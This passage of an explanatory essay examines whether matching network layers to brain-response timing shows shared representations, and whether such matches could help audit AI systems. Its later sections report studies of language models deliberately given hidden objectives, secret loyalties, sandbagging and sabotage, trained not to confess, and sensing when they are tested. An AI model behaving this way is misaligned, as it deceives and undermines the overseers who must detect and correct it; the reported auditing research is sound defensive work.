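A null model simulates the results we would expect if the claim were false. A good one keeps the similarity between neighbouring layers. To test whether noise could produce the order of the peaks, the analyst can shift the brain recording in time relative to the stimulus, moving the part that runs past the end back to the beginning. Nastase suggests this circular shift, among other methods, for testing encoding models. The recording keeps its slow fluctuations but no longer lines up with the words the person heard. The analyst then recalculates the curves, the peaks and the layer–latency correlation for each of many shifts. Because the layers do not change, this shows how often similar layers line up with unrelated brain activity.

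A circular shift cannot rule out the two-stage explanation, because in that case the network really does match the brain. Goldstein and colleagues ran a better test on GPT-2 XL, in which they replaced the middle layers with blends of the first and last. In the constructed example, the blends would be identical to the real layers, so the test would correctly give no evidence of further stages.

GPT-2 XL's real layers did better than the blends, which is much stronger evidence for shared intermediate steps than the shuffling test provides. The evidence would be stronger still if the researchers had chosen the blend weights that best imitate each real layer, because this would allow for an uneven shift between the two stages. The result counts against a two-stage explanation, but three or four stages could still explain the match, so it does not show that all 48 layers have a counterpart in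 the brain.

### Comparing whole trajectories

All of these checks still reduce each layer to one peak time. Dynamical similarity analysis instead compares the rules by which activity changes from one moment to the next. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced the method for recurrent networks and brain circuits. It has four steps:

1. Record how the activity of each system changes over time.
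2. Describe each moment by its activity together with the activity at several earlier moments. This longer description makes it possible to approximate complicated behaviour with a linear rule.
3. Find the matrix *A* that best predicts the next moment from the current one, so that *x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ *A* *x*(*t*).
4. Measure how different the two matrices are after rotating or reflecting one system to match the other as closely as possible.

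The distance in the last step is

*d* = min ‖*A*₁ − *C* *A*₂ *C*⁻¹‖

where *C* can be any rotation or reflection, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose one unit in a system keeps 50% of its activity at each step and another keeps 90%. A second system has the same two units in the opposite order. Swapping them makes the matrices identical, so the distance is 0. In a third system both units keep 50%, and no rotation can hide the difference, so its distance from the first system is 0.4.

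Ostrow and colleagues tested dynamical similarity analysis on 240 recurrent networks of several designs, all trained to remember the latest pulse on each of three input channels. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve the task in the same way, with one stable state for each of the eight possible memories, so the distances between them should be close to zero. Dynamical similarity analysis gave this result, whereas a standard comparison of the shapes of their activity separated networks of different designs.

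They also tested the opposite case, using three kinds of network that make decisions by different rules. They adjusted the inputs until the average activity of all three followed the same path, so comparing average shapes could not distinguish the networks. Dynamical similarity analysis could distinguish them, because random noise pushed individual runs off the path and the networks responded differently. Averaging recordings before comparing them discards this information.

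These tests used artificial networks, most of them with known rules, so they do not show how well the method works on noisy brain recordings. The method also cannot replace a latency measurement. If one system responds exactly like another but 50 ms later, the two follow the same rule, so the method gives a distance of zero. The analyst must still decide how long a recurrent step lasts. Activity that falls to 90% of its value every 10 ms falls to 81% every 20 ms, so the result depends on whether a step is assigned 10 or 20 ms. For a feedforward network processing a photograph, the analyst would have to treat the layers as equally spaced moments.

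A shared stimulus could also explain some of the similarity, as with the brainstem and the speech-generating networks. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes an extension that separates the effects of the input from a system's own dynamics and compares each part. This could help with recordings of speech.

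## What a timing match shows about a layer's representations

When a timing match passes the checks for artefacts, the layer and the brain response probably correspond. A researcher needs further assumptions to conclude that the layer represents what the brain represents, and the timing experiments test only some of those assumptions.

### From a shared latency to a shared representation

Suppose a layer in a speech network peaks at the same moment as the brain's response to the start of the voice, and a researcher concludes that the layer represents voicing as the brain does. The full argument has four premises:

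1. The layer and the brain response match in time.
2. Timing marks a stage of processing, so a match in time puts both at the same stage.
3. The same stage carries the same content, in this case when the voice starts.
4. Later processing uses that content in the same way in both systems.

The premise about use comes from the strict definition of a representation.

Experiments test the match in time directly, but researchers mostly assume that timing marks a stage of processing. For signal time, this assumption is weak even within the network. A burst 80 ms into a recording falls at roughly the 80 ms position in every layer that keeps fine timing, so a peak there does not identify a particular layer. Layer order does mark a stage in the network, but a moment in time may not mark one in the brain. In the MEG recordings by Kietzmann and colleagues, for example, the same distinction peaked in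 three groups of visual areas at once. Five layers can also match brain responses in perfect order when the brain has only two stages.

Some methods test for shared content better than others. The peaks in the speech comparison carry almost no information about content, because each curve averages 64 feature maps, and very different maps can have the same average. A similarity curve does measure shared content to some extent, but through its height rather than its latency. In DINOv3, for instance, the order of the layers closely matched the timing of brain responses, but the layers predicted those responses weakly.

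Neither peaks nor similarity curves test whether later processing uses the content.

### Four conclusions and what would refute them

A researcher can draw a weaker conclusion that needs fewer premises. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar waveform | Both signals rise and fall at the same moments | With new sounds, the unwarped curves peak at different times |
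| Similar order of information | Both systems make the same distinctions in the same sequence | The network separates animals from objects before it separates faces from other pictures, and the brain does the reverse |
| Similar content | At the matching point, both systems distinguish the same stimuli | Two stimuli produce the same activations in the layer but reliably different brain responses at the matching time, or the reverse |
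| Similar use | Later processing relies on the content for the same purpose | Removing the content from the layer changes the network's output, but removing it from the brain response leaves the corresponding behaviour intact |

Research on sentence rhythm shows that a similar waveform can reveal little about what a layer represents. When people hear a steady stream of four-word sentences at four words a second, their brain activity has rhythms at 4, 2 and 1 Hz, the rates of the words, phrases and sentences. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* describes how Frank and Yang reproduced these rhythms with word2vec, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers and never combines words into sentences. Every sentence had the order adjective, noun, verb, noun, so a number that is high for nouns peaks twice a second and one that is high for verbs peaks once a second. The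 rhythm alone therefore cannot show whether the brain tracks sentences or only kinds of words.

The four conclusions do not form a strict hierarchy, because two systems can represent some of the same content without representing it in the same order. For instance, DINOv3's gradients predicted brain activity but did not follow its sequence.

Researchers also have to decide how similar two systems must be before their content counts as the same. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's by no more than one brain differs from another. This is reasonable because no two people's brains respond identically. But a network could meet this standard on ordinary photographs and still fail on other pictures.

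### Equal latency, different content

In this constructed example, people view a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square. One network layer responds only to contour and another only to colour. The brain response distinguishes both contour and colour, most clearly at 120 ms. The table shows how different the two pictures in each pair are in the two layers and in the brain.

| Pair | Contour layer | Colour layer | Brain, 120 ms |
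|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle–red square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle–green circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle–green square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square–green circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square–green square | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green circle–green square | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each layer's correlation with the brain is 0.5. If noise obscures the brain's distinctions at other times, both similarity curves peak at 120 ms and at the same height. Yet the correlation between the two layers is −0.5, and they have no content in common. A researcher could not tell from the latency and strength of the match alone which layer carried contour.

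If a researcher showed only the red pictures, the contour layer would still distinguish the circle from the square but the colour layer would not, so the colour layer could not account for any difference in the brain response. The researcher could also train a program to tell circles from squares using brain responses to the red pictures, then test it on responses to the green ones. If the program could tell the green shapes apart using responses at 120 ms, those responses would contain information about contour that did not depend on colour.

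Natural photographs make the problem harder because contour and colour often go together, as in curved yellow bananas and round red tomatoes. In an experiment with only red circles and green squares, the two layers would have identical dissimilarity matrices, and the colour layer would match a brain response that carried only contour information.

### Stimuli that a layer does not distinguish

Researchers control for colour only if they already suspect that it matters. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used a test that doesn't require such a guess. A model metamer is an artificial stimulus that produces nearly the same activations in a layer as a natural one. For example, if a layer only adds two input values, (3, 1) and (2, 2) are metamers because both give 4.

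To make a metamer of a photograph, Feather and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted its pixels in 24,000 small steps to minimise

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

where *A* is the layer's activations for the photograph and *A*′ its activations for the altered noise. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than would happen by chance and the network gave both the same label. In a feedforward network, later layers receive only what this layer passes on, so their activations match too.

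If the human visual system discards the same information as the layer, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object as the original picture. Feather and colleagues asked people for the object's category rather than whether the two pictures looked identical, because people can notice differences that do not matter for recognition.

They made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories. Participants saw each picture for 300 ms, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose a category. One group of 22 people saw metamers from five networks, and another group of 21 saw metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people were worse at recognizing metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) for the last layers. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them the same way as the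 photographs. In a similar experiment, 20 listeners tried to identify one of 793 words in metamers from two speech-recognition networks, and their accuracy also fell sharply for late layers.

Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Adversarial training, which uses pictures subtly altered to cause errors, made the metamers easier to recognise. But late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural pictures in every network.

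Networks that matched brain activity well also showed this failure. The first five vision networks included those ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of brain prediction. Across 26 vision networks, how well a layer predicted activity in four visual areas did not correlate significantly with how recognisable its metamers were. Across 17 auditory networks, the correlation for the whole auditory cortex was −0.06. The vision networks all had fairly similar brain scores, which would make a correlation hard to find, but their metamers revealed large differences that the brain scores did not reflect.

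These brain scores measured how strong a match was, not when it occurred, but similarity curves have the same weakness. A layer's activations are nearly identical for a photograph and its metamer, so an encoding model predicts nearly the same brain response to both at every moment. Recording MEG while people view both would be a demanding test of whether the layer and the brain represent the same content. If the brain responses differed reliably at the layer's matching latency, the brain would be distinguishing something at that moment that the layer's activations do not.

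Recognition experiments cannot provide this evidence, because recognition depends on the whole visual system rather than one area at one time. *MAME* (2025), which describes a way to find metamers using people's responses as feedback, cites fMRI evidence that object-selective areas represent objects partly as textures. Such an area might respond in the same way to two pictures that a person can easily tell apart. Feather and colleagues accept that a layer's representation could exist somewhere in the brain even if it fails the test, and that failure shows only that the representation is not enough to explain recognition. Passing also reveals little, because a network that copied its input would pass.

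The results could also depend on which metamers the researchers make. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* cautions that any experiment uses a small subset of a model's metamers and that the method of making them can strongly affect the outcome. Feather and colleagues tried several methods, and recognition stayed poor with all of them, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

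Much of the mismatch is specific to each network. Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers, and the metamers they recognised best tended to be the ones people recognised best. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers become easier to recognise when researchers switch between several networks while making them, whereas late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable. What several networks share may therefore be closer to human vision than any one of them, which is a reason to compare brain responses with a group of networks.

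### Two clocks that show the same time

Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers often get the logic of these comparisons backwards. If a network works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain data. Researchers commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when they infer from such a correlation that the network works as the brain does.

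Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same and show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so opening one would not reveal how the other works. The example fits timing comparisons especially well because the clocks always match.

They also point out that researchers apply the rule unevenly. If a correlation with brain data proved that a network worked like a brain, no network that clearly worked differently would show one. Yet when a network makes an error that no person would make, researchers usually conclude that it needs better training or a different design, not that the earlier correlation was wrong. This suggests that they never regarded the correlation as proof.

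The logical point is correct, but it does not make a match worthless as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a match changes the odds of a shared mechanism as follows:

odds after the match = odds before × *P*(match if shared) / *P*(match if not shared)

Suppose a researcher thinks a shared mechanism is 20% likely and would produce a match 90% of the time. If unrelated systems would match 60% of the time, a match raises the probability of a shared mechanism only to 27%. If they would match 5% of the time, it rises to 82%. Tests of untrained networks and simple stimulus features help estimate how often unrelated systems match. That rate may be high for the speech networks, since the network and brain signals both follow the same sound. It is probably lower for the layer order of vision networks, because untrained versions showed the reverse order.

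Guest and Martin would not accept the calculation without supporting facts. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. The melting point of one sample of a chemical element applies to every other sample, but the melting point of one piece of wax does not apply to all wax, because waxes differ in composition. The two inferences have the same form, so their reliability depends on facts about the material. An inference from latency to content likewise needs evidence that responses with the same latency tend to carry the same content, which the contour and colour layers show we cannot simply assume.

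Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a standard proposed by Cao and Yamins, under which a model can explain a system without having the same internal structure, as long as the two correspond at a suitable level of abstraction. At such a level, the two clocks share a mechanism because both count the beats of an oscillator. We can't infer this from their faces alone, since a sundial also shows the time without counting anything.

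### The argument that hard tasks have few solutions

The best defence of model–brain comparison is that if a task is hard enough, evolution and training may have to arrive at similar mechanisms. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. According to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

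In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems about pairs of networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula converts one layer's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if each unit in one layer corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from scaling. Encoding models test something close to weak alignment. Strong alignment is much stricter, but the first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, it follows from weak alignment in two successive layers.

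In a simple example, one network has two units with the values *a* and *b*, and another has two units with the values *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. These layers are weakly aligned, since adding and subtracting converts one into the other. Both networks then replace negative values with zero. For *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, both produce (0, 0). For *a* = 0 and *b* = −1, the first still produces (0, 0), but the second produces (0, 1). No formula can convert the first network's output into the second's, because it would have to turn (0, 0) into both (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the next layers use all of these values and still align, the units must have corresponded one to one from the start.

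A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. If two networks have no redundant units and their final layers are weakly aligned, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, except in rare cases. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between brains and networks is probably inevitable when both are minimal solutions to hard tasks.

If the conditions held for brains, this would be a strong reply to Guest and Martin, because it would supply the facts that their argument requires. But nobody has shown that they do. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the need to save energy favours brains without redundancy, but leave measuring this to future work. They also assume that training does not lead networks into the rare exceptions. The theorems require the two systems to solve the same task and to match at the end already, whereas people use vision for much more than labelling photographs. *From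 Prediction to Understanding* (2025) also suggests that networks may explain less about the brain because they did not develop under the constraints of evolution.

Another limit is that two systems that share a task can represent photographs similarly and still differ on other inputs. The metamer results show this, since networks trained to recognise the same objects often fail to recognise one another's late-layer metamers. This does not contradict the theorems, which cover only inputs that belong to the task, because metamers that look like noise arguably do not.

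The theorems also do not apply to timing in milliseconds. At most, they could explain why the order of layers matches the order of brain responses, and that match may not require a shared task. Training DINOv3 on microscope images of cells, which most people rarely see, also raised its layer–latency correlation.

### Interventions that test use

A researcher can find out whether a system uses some information by changing that information and measuring the effect. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes intervention as central to explaining how a mechanism works. None of the layer–latency correlations described above comes from such an experiment.

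In a network, a researcher can remove information from a layer while leaving the rest of its activity intact. Suppose that voicing changes a layer's activations *x* only along one direction *u*, a list of numbers with length 1. The researcher replaces *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *u*) *u*

Removing the direction *u* = (0, 1) from *x* = (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). If the network confuses "b" with "p" after the voicing direction is removed, but still tells "b" from "d", its output depends on the voicing information in that layer. Removing other directions that carry as much activity should have less effect. Otherwise, the errors might come from general damage. If removing the voicing direction changes nothing, the network may not use the information, or it may hold a copy elsewhere.

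Editing the information is more convincing than removing it, because the researcher can predict a specific result. For example, the researcher gives the network "ba" but sets the voicing component to its usual value for "pa". If the network then outputs "pa", later layers use that component as information about voicing. *From Prediction to Understanding* notes that researchers can already steer language models with such targeted changes and suggests that the results could provide hypotheses to test in the brain.

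Sexton and Love also intervened on a network by replacing a layer's activations with translated brain activity. Their experiment tested whether the network could use information from the brain, but not whether the brain uses that information.

The corresponding experiment in the brain is to disrupt the response at the matching time. A magnetic pulse through the scalp can briefly disturb the cortex beneath it, and in animals, researchers can use light to control genetically modified neurons. If a layer best matches a visual area at 120 ms, a pulse that disturbs the area at about that time should impair behaviour that depends on the layer's content. Pulses at other times, or over another area, should impair it less. Kar and DiCarlo's inactivation of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex showed that the brain needs this area to recognise objects in some pictures, but it did not target a particular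 moment in the response.

If the same area carries both contour and colour at 120 ms, even a well-timed pulse would disturb both, and people might get worse at naming shapes and colours. Testing one of them separately requires a more selective intervention, such as stimulating only the neurons that respond to contour. The brainstem is even harder to test, because it lies deep in the head and the language difference there is less than a millisecond.

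Combining the two interventions would give the best evidence of similar use. For each picture, the researcher measures how much the network's accuracy falls when contour is removed from the layer, and how much people's accuracy falls when a pulse disrupts the brain at the matching time. If accuracy falls most for the same pictures in both, and this agreement disappears when the pulse comes earlier or later, the two systems probably depend on similar information at that stage. If the network fails on pictures that people still recognise, that weakens the claim of similar use but does not necessarily refute it, because other parts of the brain may compensate for a brief disruption.

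## Whether timing matches can be used to audit an AI system

An audit examines one AI system to establish whether it has a stated property or defect. The defect might be a speech recogniser that fails on one accent, or a chatbot that secretly favours one country's interests. A timing match would help an auditor only if it changed predictably when the defect was present. To be useful, an audit also has to deliver four things:

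- A claim about one system. The auditor has to say whether this system has the defect, not whether systems of its kind tend to have it.
- Known error rates. These are the share of defective systems that the audit misses and the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags.
- Stability. The result should stay the same after changes that do not affect what the system does, such as storing its weights with fewer decimal places.
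- Relevance to behaviour. A failed check should point to something the system does or would do.

### Finding out what a network was trained on

The most promising use of timing would be to reveal what kind of data a network was trained on. In the speech networks of Beguš and colleagues, peak timing differed with the training language. Suppose a company says it trained a speech generator only on English, and an auditor suspects it also used Spanish recordings without permission. If Spanish training delays the peaks in a layer, a late peak would be evidence against the company's claim, even if the company had deleted its records.

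*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* gives some support to the idea that exposure affects how a network compares with the brain. The better a speech network learned patterns specific to a language, the more closely it matched activity in the auditory cortex beyond the primary area. This result is about the strength of the match, not its timing.

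An auditor can detect a network's training language without a brain recording. They can train some reference networks on English and others on Spanish, measure when the layers peak, and see which group the company's network resembles. The brain's latency is the same whichever network it is compared with, so subtracting it cannot change the difference between two networks. For example, two layers that peak at 30.2 and 31.1 ms are 0.9 ms apart. If the brain peaks at 29.7 ms, the layers lag it by 0.5 and 1.4 ms, which is still a difference of 0.9 ms.

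The auditor could instead use recordings from both groups of listeners and check which group's average latency is closer to the network's peak. The midpoint between the two averages in the EEG experiment is about 30.1 ms, so the rule would label a network "Spanish" if it peaked later than that. The auditor would use the brain data only to set this cut-off, which is probably a bad one because a network has no ear or auditory nerve to delay its response. English-trained and Spanish-trained networks might peak at 19 and 20 ms, and the rule would label them all "English". A cut-off halfway between the two groups of reference networks would avoid this problem.

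Similarity curves use the brain data in a more complicated way but have the same limit. The auditor calculates them from the network's activations and a fixed set of brain recordings, so they cannot reveal anything about the network that its activations do not already contain. A brain recording can still suggest which features of the activations to examine, especially if the audit is about human perception. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a network treats a borderline syllable as Spanish speakers do. Even then, it would be cheaper to ask Spanish speakers to label the syllable and compare their answers with the network's output.

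### Single systems, harmless changes and behaviour

A timing test would struggle to identify which language a single network was trained on, with or without brain data, because latency varies even between networks trained on the same recordings. Suppose the average latency differs by 0.9 ms between the languages, with a standard deviation of 1 ms among networks trained on the same language. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify only 67% of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher could easily detect the average difference by comparing hundreds of networks, but an auditor has only one to judge.

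Timing also fails the stability requirement. A developer could change a speech network's measured latency by shifting its feature maps, with almost no effect on the sound. The analyst's choices matter too, since taking absolute values reversed the direction of the language difference. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar weakness in brain scores, where seemingly harmless changes to the scoring method can change which networks rank highest.

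Relevance to behaviour is the hardest requirement to meet. A timing match does not show that later processing uses the information in a layer. Showing that requires an intervention. Many defects also appear only in particular situations. A chatbot with a secret loyalty may process an audiobook just as an ordinary chatbot does, in which case its layers would match a listener's brain equally well. It is also unclear what an auditor should compare the chatbot with, because no brain recording shows how a system without a secret loyalty should respond.

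The timing experiments came closest to testing defective systems when Cichy and colleagues included vision networks that were untrained or trained on random labels. Layer order distinguished these networks from the one trained on objects, but a simple accuracy test would have distinguished them without brain data.

### How much a pass should reassure an auditor

A check can have an impressive pass rate and still say almost nothing about whether a system is defective. Suppose 10% of systems have a certain defect, and a timing check passes 95% of sound systems and 90% of defective ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a timing check. Among 1,000 systems, the results would be:

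| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Defective | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

Of the 945 systems that pass, 90 are defective, so a pass lowers the probability of a defect only from 10% to about 9.5%. A failure is slightly more informative because it raises the probability to 18%, but most systems that fail are still sound.

The check is weak because sound and defective systems pass it at nearly the same rate. If only 10% of defective systems passed, a pass would lower the probability of a defect to about 1.2%. A developer who reported only that 95% of sound systems pass would leave out the most important figure, the pass rate for defective systems.

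Adding more weak checks has limited benefit. A system that passed ten independent checks with these rates would still have about a 6% probability of a defect, and 40% of sound systems would fail at least one check. Real timing checks would probably do worse because they would reuse the same layers and recordings and so would not be independent.

### An experiment with planted defects

Researchers could measure the error rates of a timing check by planting defects in some networks and asking people to find them. The people who score the networks must not know which ones are defective. The experiment could work as follows:

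1. One team trains 60 speech-recognition networks. It gives 30 of them a defect, such as hearing "b" as "p" whenever a faint tone is present. The other 30 get the same amount of extra training on recordings in which the tone has no effect.
2. Before anyone measures the networks, the scorers write down which sounds, layer, latency measure and cut-off they will use.
3. One group of scorers sorts the networks by how well their timing matches brain recordings.
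4. Another group sorts them using the same network measurements but no brain recordings. A further group uses brain recordings shifted in time, so that they no longer line up with the sounds.
5. The team reveals which networks are defective, and the researchers count the missed defects and false alarms in each group.

Comparing the groups would show how much the brain recordings help. If scorers did equally well without them, an auditor would have no reason to collect them.

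Sixty networks would be enough to detect a strong effect but not a weak one. If the scorers caught all 30 defective networks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The researchers would need about 430 networks of each kind for an 80% chance of distinguishing a pass rate of 95% from one of 90%. This might be practical for small speech networks, but it would be very expensive for large language models.

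The way the team plants the defect can also affect the result. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied language models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours. In one published set, this training had also lowered the models' general conversation score to 86% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a different method and tested nine tools for discovering the hidden behaviour. One tool, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if that layer were its last. Its results improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most.

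Similar damage could mislead the scorers in a timing experiment. Raugel and colleagues found that the layer–latency correlation depends on training, so clumsy retraining to plant a defect might weaken the correlation regardless of what the defect was. The scorers would then seem to detect the defect when they had only detected damage from the retraining.

Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by blending the retrained weights with the original ones:

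*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(retrained)

If a weight was 2.0 originally and 3.0 after retraining, a *q* of 0.7 gives 2.7. A larger *q* keeps more of the planted behaviour but less of the original model's abilities. The team would have to check that the defect was still present after blending.

### Auditing methods that researchers have tested with planted defects

Researchers have already run experiments like this on other auditing methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. Three of four teams that did not know the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

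People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that take their place. A single agent found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent wrote tests for specified behaviours, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Anthropic cautions that it developed and tested the first agent on the same hidden-objective model, so the 13% and 42% may not apply to other models.

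Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
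|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, using prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, using prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, using prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

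A timing check would have to improve on the 35.5% that the agent achieved by conversation alone. The tools that read or changed the models' activations all did worse overall than the three best conversational tools, although they sometimes helped a great deal. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts.

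Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, partly because the agent still has to think of the right hypothesis. This would be a serious problem for audits based on timing, because an auditor who found an unusual latency in layer 20 would not know from that whether to look for flattery, a secret loyalty or a harmless quirk.

Success also depended heavily on the training method, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the main test measured how often the agent missed one, but not how often it would wrongly flag a model that had none.

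False alarms were a major problem in a test led by the UK AI Security Institute and reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of auditors tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or performing below their true ability in an evaluation. The benign models had odd but harmless habits that could mislead the auditors. The auditors classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to estimate error rates.

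In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two benign models. A human auditor correctly classified all five within two hours, using transcripts from an automated testing agent. The agent's reports and scores clearly flagged only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence against the other two.

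This test was easier than many real audits would be, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. It was also small. Even a method that missed 63% of such saboteurs would catch three out of three about one time in 20. The result is still more useful to an auditor than any timing correlation described above, because the method separated particular defective systems from particular sound ones. None of these tests used brain recordings.

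### Other ways neuroscience could improve AI safety

Although timing matches are weak evidence, neuroscience may still be useful for AI safety. Mineault and colleagues point out that people cope with unfamiliar situations far better than current AI systems do. For example, a tiny change to a photograph can make a vision network label a chihuahua as a microwave, while a person notices no difference. They propose building detailed models of the brain's sensory systems, finding out what makes those systems robust, and using the same features in AI systems. They also consider training AI systems on brain data and borrowing neuroscientists' methods for studying networks.

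These proposals use the brain as a source of designs and methods, not as a standard that a finished system must match. Mineault and colleagues themselves criticize brain scores. They plotted visual brain scores on nine datasets and found that the scores had barely changed in six years, although networks had improved greatly on other benchmarks. They suggest that the networks may be too similar to one another, and that the scores may be noisy and distinguish poorly between them.

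In one study, a language model trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. An auditor therefore could not use a brain score to determine which of these two goals a model had been trained for. The study measured the strength of the match, not its latency, but a latency taken from the same similarity curves would probably not separate the models any better.

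Mineault and colleagues also explain why an AI auditor needs indirect evidence less than a neuroscientist does. A neuroscientist usually records a small, noisy sample of a brain's activity and has few ways to change that activity precisely. An auditor with full access can read every weight and activation without noise, give the network any input, and replace or delete parts of it. Comparing the network with a brain recording brings back much of the noise that this access avoids. An outside auditor might lack this access, but then could not measure the timing of the layers either.

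#### A theory of consciousness as a guide

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used a theory of the brain without matching any latencies. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The theory suggested looking in a language model for a small set of representations that the model can put into words and use for many purposes.

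To find them, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

where *h*(layer) is the layer's activity at one position in a text and *h*(final) is the last layer's activity at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a tiny change in the first affects the second. If raising an activation by 0.1 raises a value in the last layer by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the two effects are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts, so that the result would reflect the model's general tendencies and not one particular context. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J* and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words.

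These lists sometimes contained information useful to an auditor. When a model was being tested, words such as "fake" and "fictional" could appear in its middle layers even though it did not mention the test. Removing these representations sometimes caused harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

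This evidence is more relevant to an audit than a timing match because it concerns a particular model and includes interventions that change the model's behaviour, but it does not provide error rates. The lens revealed signs of planted behaviour in two models, which is too few to estimate how many defects it would miss, and a model without defects might also produce suspicious words.

The success of the lens is not strong evidence that language models work like brains. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the brain's workspace is thought to depend on recurrent loops, whereas the sharing they observed happens within a single forward pass. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the workspace model of Dehaene, Naccache and Changeux with inspiring much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache also reviewed the work, and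 they disclose in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is expert feedback from people with a stake in the theory, not an independent test. But an auditor doesn't need the theory to be right, because the lens can be tested, like any other tool, on models with and without planted defects.

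### Modest uses for timing matches

A timing match could help an auditor decide which layers to test first. Suppose an auditor suspects that a vision network relies on background colour to recognise animals, and wants to remove colour information from one layer at a time to see which removal changes the output. If brain responses carry colour information most clearly at 120 ms, the auditor could reasonably start with the layers that best match the brain at that time. The evidence would come from removing the colour information, so a wrong guess about where to start would only waste some time.

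This shortcut would rarely save much work, because the auditor could train a simple classifier to read colour from every layer. That needs no brain data and measures the relevant information directly. Timing would be worth adding only if it found the right layer more often than the classifiers did. Researchers could test this on networks where they already know the right layer.

Brain timing may be more useful for choosing test pictures. In the monkey experiments by Kar and colleagues, the pictures that even deeper vision networks got wrong tended to be the ones where object information took longest to appear in the brain. An auditor could test a vision system for a car or a medical scanner on such pictures and judge it by its answers. Pictures that people are slow to recognise might work nearly as well and would be much easier to collect.

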